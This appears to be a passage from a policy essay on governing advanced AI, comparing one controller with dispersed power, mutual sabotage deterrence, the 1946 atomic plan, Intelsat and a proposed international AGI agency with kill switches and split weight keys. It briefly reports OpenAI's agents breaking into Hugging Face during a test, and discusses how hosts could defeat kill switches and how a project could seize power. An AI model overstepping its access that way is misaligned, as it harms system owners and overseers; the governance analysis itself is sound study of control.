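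There is also strong evidence that governments lack the expertise and laws to control what developers build. The American testing centre has a tiny budget and no permanent head, and companies don't have to give access to unreleased models and choose their own auditors. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, they announced the pauses as their own decisions. Governments can't easily stop a dangerous training run if they learn about it from the developer afterwards.

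These two readings are compatible. Governments can punish a company severely but know little about its unreleased models, so their power is easiest to use for purposes that need no technical knowledge, such as punishing a supplier that refuses a contract. By Pettit's standard, American AI companies are already open to domination, because officials can use broad laws against them for reasons lawmakers never contemplated. A regulator limited by a narrow statute, whose decisions judges could overrule, would formally add to the state's powers but might leave the companies less exposed to arbitrary power than they are today.

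Dwarkesh expects the opposite, arguing that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a would-be despot could use them against any model that criticised him or refused an order. That is a serious objection to a law that lets officials interpret such terms. It is weaker against a numerical limit on compute, but a regulator that wants to act on the danger itself needs terms that require judgement. The European law uses a compute threshold to identify suspect models and the much looser idea of "systemic risk" to decide what happens next.

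The shortage of expertise would be easier to fix than the gaps in the law. Bringing the American testing centre up to the British level would cost about $70 million a year, a tiny amount compared with what the companies spend, and Congress would only have to appropriate the money. But a better-informed centre that reported to the White House would also tell the president which models were worth seizing or withholding from others. If the centre also published its findings and briefed congressional committees, people outside the executive branch would have the information they needed to object.

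## One controller or several rivals

Published test results would help outsiders object to what a controller did, but would not help them resist it. They could resist more easily if, instead of one controller, many companies, states and individuals had powerful AI of their own. Supporters of this arrangement think a monopoly on AI is more dangerous than anything it would prevent. Opponents think that with so many holders, one would eventually use AI for mass murder or lose control of it.

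### The case for leaving power divided

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance would create an imbalance of power too great to last. Nobody can make a computer that is impossible to misuse, and the same is true of a general-purpose model. A regulator that insists on safe models must therefore keep the models themselves away from the public, who would get only a restricted service such as a chatbot. The few companies with the full models could do much more with them, including building the next models faster.

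Howard expected that everyone who wanted power would then try to get a full model. Rich companies and governments would train their own, for about $100 million at 2023 prices, and others would steal one or seek jobs that gave them control of one. The licensing board would become "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He conceded that licensing would do little harm if AI progress soon hit a limit. His objection applies if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, which is also when a controller seems most necessary.

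Howard also thinks that nobody could enforce licences without monitoring personal computers, because volunteers could pool their gaming hardware to train a model. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 home computers for a year, if each had a tenth of an H100's computing power. Slow home connections would greatly increase that number, and recruiting so many people secretly would be hard. But as algorithms improve, training an equally capable model will take fewer computers.

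Howard would instead regulate what people do with AI. People who caused harm would be liable, anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would protect dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. He reasons that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A test could count as a use, but a law that covered tests inside a company would already be regulating development.

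Howard also thought there was plenty of time. He cited an estimate that transformative AGI had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. By February 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033, though they used a less demanding definition.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose licensing for related reasons. Howard repeats their list of the risks if only a handful of companies could build the best models. One security flaw could affect everyone, and one model's mistakes could get a person rejected everywhere. The companies would also set the limits of acceptable speech, influence public opinion and perhaps capture their regulator.

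In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience over restricting who may have AI. A resilient society is better able to withstand and recover from attacks. A restriction fails once the technology leaks or becomes cheap, and a society that relied on the restriction will have few people experienced in defending against AI. Email filters, by contrast, stop a fraudulent message no matter which model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to build such defences. Resilience is worth having even if they are wrong about the pace, but it might not be enough.

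The investor Peter Thiel considers a totalitarian world state a catastrophe in its own right. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he argued that people respond to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI by asking for world government, and that a would-be world ruler would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He said that controlling AI everywhere would mean controlling all the world's computers.

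Bostrom's discussion of universal surveillance shows that Thiel isn't inventing the connection. But a danger can be real even if somebody could exploit it. Fear also hasn't produced a world government so far. After Hiroshima, many prominent people said that only a world government could prevent nuclear war, but the great powers refused to create one. Thiel is also awkwardly placed to make this argument, because he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and spies.

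### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares the two arrangements in more detail. Its single project would be an agency that builds AI and is closely tied to the American government. China would still have its projects, so even the centralised option leaves at least one rival.

Merging the Western companies into one project would end the race between them, but Forethought gives reasons to think the benefit would be smaller than it seems. Teams inside the project might race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition can also encourage safety, because companies examine one another's systems and customers may prefer safer products.

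The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all Western compute would speed up the American project, and a bigger lead would make it safer to slow down later. But China might pool its own compute in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A large project would also be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause at the most dangerous moment.

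A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more tempting target, and thieves might attack before its defences were ready. It could also have more staff and buildings to protect if it grew larger than all the separate projects combined. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

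A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no competitor to expose its misconduct or push it to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the White House. Its founders could require it to sell access or accept oversight, but a later leader could reverse these policies.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, while stressing that anyone who feels confident either way shouldn't. It sees a large increase in the risk of a coup and little reduction in the risk of AI taking over, because a more intense race with China would offset the calmer one at home. It also thinks the government could make several projects secure enough. Several findings would change its mind:

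- Only a single project can be made secure.
- Governments can't regulate the race between Western companies.
- China would not respond by speeding up, perhaps because it lacks the chips.
- Someone designs reliable safeguards against a coup by the project.
- AI takeover or the spread of devastating weapons is a much bigger danger than dictatorship.

The last of these may explain much of the disagreement between Forethought and people who favour centralisation. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of catastrophe from uncontrollable AI by a fifth but adds three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the first risk at 10 percent will expect the merger to remove two points of risk and add three, and will oppose it. Someone who puts the first risk at 40 percent will expect it to remove eight points and add three, and will support it. Forethought put the risk from uncontrollable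 AI below 10 percent.

It also suggests a way to keep several projects from turning into one. The leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so the rivals would be about 11 months behind. If progress became ten times as fast, they would be about one month behind, but the leader's advantage in effective compute would stay tenfold. Each sale would, however, give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

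### Whether a secure ruler would behave well

One defender of concentrated power argued in 2026 that rule by one person with an obedient superintelligence would probably turn out well. He or she claimed that past rulers did terrible things largely because they feared overthrow, wanted their subjects' labour or land, and had advisers who lied to them. A ruler whose superintelligence made him safe, immensely rich and well informed would have none of these problems. Most people care at least a little about others, and generosity would cost such a ruler almost nothing. He would also have centuries to reflect and correct his mistakes. The defender put the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent, depending mostly on who takes power.

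The second half of the argument is that giving everyone such AI would be worse. A gun gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but an AI that can improve itself and invent weapons can turn a little power into a great deal. Whoever attacked first might win, so the most ruthless would have an advantage. Stopping such attacks would require surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent. The argument applies only to AI this capable. Its proponent favours wide access to weaker models and would rather delay superintelligence altogether.

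An opponent replied that King Leopold II treated Belgians well because they could hold him to account, and treated the Congolese horribly because they couldn't. The defence is that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with superintelligence would need nothing from his subjects. The opponent's second example is harder to dismiss, because the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and this made it easier to push them aside. But settlers wanted their land, and a ruler with the resources of space might want nothing comparable.

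A ruler who is neither greedy nor afraid can still do harm. He might, for example, sincerely want to convert everyone to his religion. He also may not have an honest adviser, since rulers have often preferred flatterers and this one could order his AI to flatter him. Ordinary people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, and absolute power removes that pressure along with the fear. No ruler has ever been as secure as this one would be, so we can't tell from history whether security or accountability matters more.

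The estimate of 1 to 10 percent is a reason to prefer a group. If each member of a nine-person board had a 5 percent chance of being horrible, and those chances were independent, the chance of a horrible majority would be about one in 30,000. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a ruthless person ambitious enough to get onto the board may bring allies. Even so, the proponent agrees that a small cooperative group is probably safer than one ruler. Under Pettit's definition, even a kind ruler dominates everyone if nobody can remove them.

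### Whether attack is cheaper than defence

In response to the danger of wide access, Howard argues that most people are not bad and would use powerful AI to create things and to protect one another. More defenders help if each can add to a common defence, as programmers do when they repair shared software, but they help much less if a single successful attack can kill millions.

The table gives the chance of at least one successful attack in 20 years, assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently.

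| Serious attempts per year | Defences stop 99% | Defences stop 99.9% | Defences stop 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 86% | 18% |

A controller with a 1 percent chance of seizing power each year would have an 18 percent chance of doing so over the same period. If an attack and a takeover were equally bad, and the controller stopped every attack, dispersal would be safer only if its defences were almost perfect. They would have to stop more than 99 percent of attacks if there were one attempt a year, and more than 99.99 percent if there were a hundred. In practice, a controller would miss some attacks, which favours dispersal. A permanent tyranny might also be worse than an attack from which the world recovered, which would favour dispersal too.

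Few groups have tried to kill as many people as possible. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in Tokyo in the early 1990s killed no one. Its nerve gas attack on the city's subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Aum's failures suggest that the need for practical skill has protected us as much as the rarity of such groups. AI that could guide an amateur through each step would weaken that protection, though the amateur would still need materials and equipment that governments can control.

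Better AI can favour attackers for a while and then favour defenders, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe pointed out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and attackers get in if they find at least one that the defenders missed. If each side has a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attackers have an 85 percent chance of getting in. That chance rises to almost 100 percent when both sides improve to 50 percent, but falls to 18 percent when both reach 99 percent, because the defenders miss so little.

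The attackers' chance would fall further if defenders got the better AI first. If defenders find 99 percent of the flaws and attackers find 50 percent, the attackers' chance is about 10 percent. This supports giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Early access doesn't require a permanent monopoly. But the calculation assumes that users install each fix immediately. GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox's security fixes, which shows that defenders can lose even after finding a flaw.

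Biological defence is slower than software defence. Defenders can copy a software repair in seconds, but a vaccine needs testing, factories and people willing to take it. Ventilation, masks and early detection work against many diseases, and defenders can put them in place before an attack. Doing so still takes years, which is an argument for starting now and for keeping the most dangerous biological abilities out of open models in the meantime.

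Supporters of dispersal need defence to work in every field where a small group could cause mass harm, including fields nobody has thought of yet. A single exception would justify controlling that particular ability, but it would justify a general monopoly on AI only if the dangerous ability couldn't be separated from the rest. If the danger is an AI that escapes its owner's control, wide access means more owners who might make the fatal mistake, even if they all mean well.

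### Mutual sabotage

States might also prevent domination without creating a controller, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that comes close to achieving it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this approach and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the other side would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to dominate the world because its rivals would disable its AI before it succeeded.

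*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. States would therefore be tempted to sabotage one another, whether or not anyone planned for it. To make this temptation less dangerous, the paper proposes that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

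*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might make states restrain their own projects. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it, and states could deliberately improve both abilities.

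The hardest part of deterrence may be knowing what rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would find it harder to follow one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph data centres, but they can't detect improvements in algorithms. A state could therefore miss a rival's real bid for dominance, or mistake a far more limited project for one and bomb it.

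Timing makes this worse, because the evidence that a rival is about to dominate improves as the chance of successful sabotage falls. A rival close to superintelligence may have copied its model's weights to many places and used its AI to strengthen its defences. Suppose preventing domination is worth 100 to the threatened state. The average value of attacking is then 100 times the probability that the rival would otherwise dominate, times the probability that the sabotage succeeds.

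| Stage of the rival's project | Apparent chance that it will lead to domination | Chance that sabotage stops it | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 90% | 18 |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9 |

If the state counts the risk of war from an attack as a loss of 20, it will attack only in the middle stage. If it counts that risk as a loss of 40, it will never attack, and a rival that knows this can ignore the threat of attack. During an intelligence explosion, the middle stage might last a few weeks, which is less time than a government needs to interpret intelligence reports and agree on a response.

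The proposed transparency measures would make the estimate of danger more accurate, and putting data centres in remote places would reduce deaths from an attack. States could also agree to leave their projects open to sabotage, but this would also help criminals and terrorists.

Even a credible threat of sabotage risks escalation. *Against racing to AGI* notes that preventive war is especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. A government whose data centres are attacked may not believe that the attacker will stop there. If it has nuclear weapons and fears that its rival's AI could soon find and destroy them, it may keep them ready to launch immediately. Sabotage also only delays the target, which can rebuild and may need less compute with each attempt. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of the whole idea.

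Even if MAIM worked, it would protect only some people from domination. States too weak to sabotage a superpower's AI projects would have no veto over them, and MAIM would not stop a president from using AI against his own citizens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists. A world with MAIM might therefore contain two or three controllers, each strong at home and afraid of the others.

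### Many hands on the off switch

A 2026 proposal combines deterrence with an international agency that builds AI. The agency would gather most advanced chips at a few monitored sites and develop AI there, while member states kept the means to halt it. The agency could use its own AI only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defence, and would later let members run approved systems on more of the compute.

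There would be three ways to stop a project. The organisation could cut off a country's access to its models or compute. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with the necessary weapons could bomb the data centres, which would be in remote places. The last two would also work against the organisation itself, so its leaders could not protect a dangerous project by winning over a simple majority.

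With a 30 percent threshold, a coalition would need to win over more than 70 percent of members before it could be sure that nobody would stop it. This makes a takeover harder, but it also lets any 30 percent of members threaten to shut down hospitals and power grids that rely on the organisation's AI. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, which would reduce this danger but make a corrupt organisation harder to stop. Separate switches for training and for essential services would help more, because members could halt the development of new AI while leaving hospitals running.

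The plan also depends on knowing where the chips are and what they can do. Effective compute on the same hardware may grow about tenfold a year if better training methods and better ways of using finished models each contribute a threefold gain. A hidden cluster one-thousandth the size of an official one could then match in three years what the official one can do today. The organisation would have moved ahead by then, but the hidden project might already be dangerous.

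The proposal would pressure states that refused to join, partly by announcing in advance what might provoke an attack on their AI projects. This could persuade them that racing was hopeless, or it could start the war that the organisation was supposed to prevent. The organisation's members would also have to keep their off switches and missiles effective against the organisation itself, whose AI might be better than theirs at disabling both.

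## Designs meant to keep a controller from ruling

In March 1946, the US State Department published a plan for an international agency that would own the means of making atomic bombs but could not use that ownership to rule. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power authority, wrote it with four other consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for a committee led by Dean Acheson. People designing agencies to control AI still face most of the problems the consultants worked on.

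### Plants on every rival's territory

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium, the plants that turn it into bomb material, and the more dangerous reactors. States and companies could do everything else, including running safer reactors under licence. The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible to them, so that security would not require centralising too much power.

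The Authority was to be a building agency with a legal monopoly. Its main safeguard was to spread its plants among countries so that none had a clear advantage. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend the plants, since a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the army of the surrounding country. But if a country seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would also warn everyone at once, and the consultants estimated that the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The Authority would keep its stocks small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs, so that a thief would gain little.

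The plan avoided the guardianship dilemma by giving the agency almost no force. With only token guards, the agency could not overthrow its hosts, and it did not need to be stronger than them because they would restrain one another.

Much of this depended on the physics of uranium, because a country that seized a plant still had to produce the material and build the bombs, which gave the others time to react. There would be almost no such delay after a country seized a trained AI model.

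### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Acheson thought banning the veto was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto. Baruch also said that the United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system of control was working.

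The order of the steps was already a problem in the original plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority begin by taking control of raw materials, which required surveys of every country's uranium. The United States would hand over its plants, bombs and secrets later, in stages. The consultants reassured Americans that if the plan collapsed at any point, the United States would be in a favourable position. Soviet leaders could see that they would have to admit foreign surveyors while their rival still had the only bombs, and Baruch now wanted them to give up their veto in an organisation where the United States usually had a majority.

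Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. The Americans would not disarm without a way to check that other countries were complying. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet bomb project, already more than a year old, continued.

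The agency that eventually emerged was much weaker. The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while allowing five countries to keep theirs. The IAEA can report violations to the Security Council, where the same five countries have vetoes. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, then left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

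A sceptic can take this history as evidence that a dominant controller will never exist. States rejected the agency that would have owned the dangerous technology and accepted one that could not threaten any great power. If they do the same with AI, they will not need elaborate safeguards against the agency, but it will not give them much protection from AI either.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill replies that we should not assume countries will behave as they do today once they believe that AGI is close and that superintelligence may soon follow. They will know that they risk losing all their power if someone else gets it first, so threats to withhold chipmaking equipment, or even to go to war, would become more plausible.

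But the Soviet Union had good reason to fear the American bomb in 1946, and it responded by building its own. Fear is more likely to make a country join an agency if the country cannot catch up alone, which describes the Netherlands and Canada much better than China. MacAskill's reply therefore makes it plausible that allies would create a strong agency, but less plausible that their main rival would accept it. He himself thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to expect an intelligence explosion, and he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first drafted the plan.

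### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill models his proposed agency on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes its history. The United States was well ahead in the technology and could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that. In 1964 it set up Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

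Votes depended on expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent under the first agreement, but the most important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so with their support the United States could pass such a decision even if the Europeans had delayed it. In practice members made most decisions unanimously.

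This agreement was temporary. Negotiations for a permanent one began in 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. Over the following years, the American company that had managed the system also lost that job. Competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

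Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of an important technology and later accept a smaller share. It is weak evidence that a country would do so with AGI, because a telephone satellite could not help the United States disarm Europe. American negotiators also expected their technological lead to shrink, so they gave up influence they expected to lose anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance is growing.

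The new agency would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking allies that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The agency would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the agency's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft agreement. They would also have to show that the model could not automate much AI research.

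Countries outside the agency could remain "in good standing" by not training such models and not attacking members. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would stop trading AI with everyone else. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this arrangement is meant to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States make the rest.

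### Counting the votes

The United States would own 52 percent of the agency, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be allotted by ownership, except that companies and individuals could own shares but not vote.

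If every share counts, the United States can carry any ordinary decision alone, because the others hold only 48 percent of the vote. Major decisions need two thirds, and the nine founders together have 67 percent, only a third of a percentage point more than that. If even one of the larger allies refused, the United States would have to find support among later investors or countries in good standing. To reach two thirds, it needs 14.7 of the 48 points that others hold, or 31 percent of them. Intelsat's original rule was almost the same, requiring 12.5 points, which was also 31 percent of the votes outside the United States.

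The result changes if shares without votes don't count towards the total.

| Shares that count | American share of the vote | All nine founders | Can the United States reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the 23% for later investors | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The middle row applies if companies buy all the shares open to later investors. They would need to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two thirds, which seems unlikely if governments also want to invest. But the same row may also apply when the agency starts, before anyone has bought those shares. The last row applies if countries in good standing also have no votes, which is possible because MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for countries that stay outside.

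MacAskill's draft treaty requires two thirds of the "vote share" for major decisions but leaves unclear which shares count. The phrase most naturally excludes shares that carry no votes. His summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, the United States would need five allies, and any four of the other eight could block it. But the draft treaty omits this condition, so the United States might be able to make every major decision alone, including decisions to amend the treaty or declare a country no longer in good standing. The drafters could fix this by adding the condition to the treaty or by measuring the two thirds against all shares, including those without votes.

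Even with that fix, China would have little reason to trust the voting rules. It would not be a founder, and if it bought every share open to later investors, it would have 23 percent, plus a small part of the 10 percent. Blocking a major decision would take more than a third of the vote. China would expect to be outvoted, the same concern that led the Soviet Union to refuse to give up its veto in 1946.

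The allies' influence also depends on which decisions count as major. These include the choice of company, constraints on the model specification, the release of weights and when to deploy a model. MacAskill does not define deployment. If it means only giving the model to customers, the United States could decide alone to use a new model inside the project for AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. Allies who cared about their veto would want it to cover internal use, even though this would slow the research.

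### If the host seizes the project

Voting rules work only as long as the United States obeys them. MacAskill worries that it might take full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI, so he adds three physical safeguards.

The agency would build half its data centres outside the United States, which recalls the 1946 plan, so an American seizure would capture only half the computing power. This would delay the seized project, but not by much. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as current rates of growth in chips and algorithms imply, it doubles in a little over three months. If progress became ten times as fast, it would double in about ten days. Losing half the compute would therefore set the project back by about ten days to three months.

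Dispersing the chips does more good if the allies can use their half. The 1946 plan relied on every major power having plants of its own, so that none would fall behind if a rival seized some. Eight allies with half the chips but no copy of the model would fall behind immediately.

MacAskill would also give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one founder could use them alone, the agency would be very hard to misuse but also easy to stop by mistake. If each of nine founders independently had a 2 percent chance each year of stopping the project without good reason, the yearly chance that at least one would do so would be 17 percent. Requiring any two founders to act together would reduce the chance of an unjustified shutdown to about 1.3 percent. The United States would still need the support of at least seven of its eight allies to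 be safe from a shutdown.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a shutdown mechanism in which each of M countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends the data centres a signed message. The data centres keep running only as long as at least N messages arrive. The host country could defeat a switch that waits for a stop order by cutting the cable, but under this design cutting the cable shuts the data centres down. With nine countries and N set at four, any six could stop the project by withholding their messages. This is close to Bostrom's own example, in which two thirds of the countries can halt the data centres. It would be a weak check on the United States, though, which would need only three allies to keep the data centres running.

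Kill switches can also conflict with security against theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends keeping a government project's data centres completely disconnected from outside networks. This rules out a remote switch, so even the president would have to order a halt through a designated person inside the project. An international agency could station officers from each member at every site to enter by hand the messages that keep the machines running. The host could detain the officers, but without their messages the machines would stop.

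The harder problem is that the host's engineers would have the machines and, with enough time, could remove the part that checks for messages or replace it with one that always approves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist even secret cheating are still years away, and a government that has openly seized a data centre can take far more drastic measures than one cheating in secret. A kill switch would therefore give the other members some time, perhaps enough to stop chip deliveries or threaten retaliation, but they would still need to take those steps.

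MacAskill's remaining safeguard is to encrypt the model weights so that nobody can read them unless two thirds of the founders agree. He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. For example, this method can split a secret number between two people so that they can learn it only together. The number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so neither person learns anything about the number alone. With both points, they can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis.

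If six people must agree, the line becomes a polynomial curve of degree five, which takes at least six points to determine. The nine founders would share the key to the encrypted weights this way. A government that seized a data centre but had only its own point could not read the weights.

But a model cannot run while it is encrypted in this way, because the chips need readable weights. A project that used its AI for research would be running it nearly all the time, so a host that sent in soldiers would probably find the weights in use. Some chips can hide data from the machine's owner, but researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken these protections, and the host would have the same access. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only if it is technically feasible. At present, splitting would do little to protect a running copy, though it would protect stored copies well.

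The safeguards are more useful together than separately. Decrypting the model takes only six shares of the key, so if each founder has one share, the eight allies can do it without the United States. If the foreign data centres also hold encrypted copies, the allies could run the model after an American seizure. This arrangement comes closest to the balance that the 1946 consultants wanted. American negotiators might insist that nobody be able to decrypt the weights without the United States. That would protect the United States from its allies, but the allies would have half the chips and no model they could run on them.

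MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept foreign kill switches at all. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The allies could then keep their share of the chips from a government that broke the agreement, but they could no longer disable the rest.

### Dividing the work

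Another way to limit an agency is to give it only part of the job. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained that it went easy on the industry it was trying to build. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In Miotti's version of MAGIC, the institution that develops advanced AI would also operate the emergency kill switch, so its leaders would have to decide to stop their own project if it became dangerous. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes avoiding this problem by giving member states off switches that also work against the agency.

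But the consultants of 1946 had a good reason for combining the functions. They thought an organisation doing exciting research would attract much better staff than one that only policed others. Inspectors who never build anything may soon stop understanding what they inspect. An agency that only inspects could partly make up for this by paying well and exchanging staff with laboratories, but it would probably still know less than the developer.

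Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single American AI project less dangerous if the government creates one, though she does not argue for creating it. She suggests separating responsibilities within the project. Congress would establish a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to approve or forbid certain steps. One team would estimate the risks, and different people would manage them. Internal auditors would examine how well the whole system worked.

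The developers would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at several points in the life of each model:

- before the main training run
- after that run, before further training for particular uses
- before anyone uses the model inside the project
- each time the model receives more access to data, computers or outside systems

At each point a supermajority of the board would have to agree before work continued, but stopping would be much easier. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord, and only longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. This asymmetry is valuable because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken decision to go on. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that staff could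 abuse it to sabotage the project, and that a country afraid of losing a race may regard even a short pause as damaging.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave decisions about how to use AI to others, so that it does not become too powerful itself. This leaves a large gap in its protection against domination, because a model could pass every safety test and then help a president spy on opponents or ignore a court. She lists an internal seizure of power among the crises that a separate geopolitics division should plan for, but a division that works for the project's leaders is not well placed to stop them. To close the gap, the board's approval would need to cover who may give the model orders, which is partly a political question.

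A government could instead limit the central project to training base models. A base model is the product of the main training run, before developers turn it into an assistant or an agent. Five or more private companies would then adapt the base model, build products and sell them. The project could not charge monopoly prices for its services, lobby politicians or decide what the public's AI may say. This arrangement would also end the domestic race to train larger models, because only the project could train them. The companies would examine every model closely, which might help them find any secret loyalty in it.

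The project would still need capable AI of its own. To assess a model's dangers, it would have to turn the model into an agent and see what the agent could do, and it would want to use AI as researchers to help train the next model. Converting a base model into an agent takes much less compute than training it, so the limit on the project's use of agents would be legal, and somebody would have to monitor what it did with its computers. The companies would also need either a copy of the weights, which would give thieves more places to steal them from, or access through the project's computers, which the project could cut off.

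A companion note in Forethought's series suggests dividing AI by ability instead. An international project would monopolise only the most dangerous kinds, especially AI that can do AI research, while others developed AI for forecasting or for reasoning about ethics. The project would then monopolise a smaller part of the economy, and companies would have less reason to oppose it. MacAskill is unsure whether this is technically feasible. A model good enough at programming and mathematics to be useful in many other jobs may also be good at AI research.

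An agency that only decides who may start a large training run has no project of its own to protect, so any division of functions is easier to keep. Forethought distinguishes this arrangement from having a single developer.

### Mandates that end

MacAskill's treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Allies might accept American control for a while if they expected a fairer agreement later, as the Europeans did with Intelsat.

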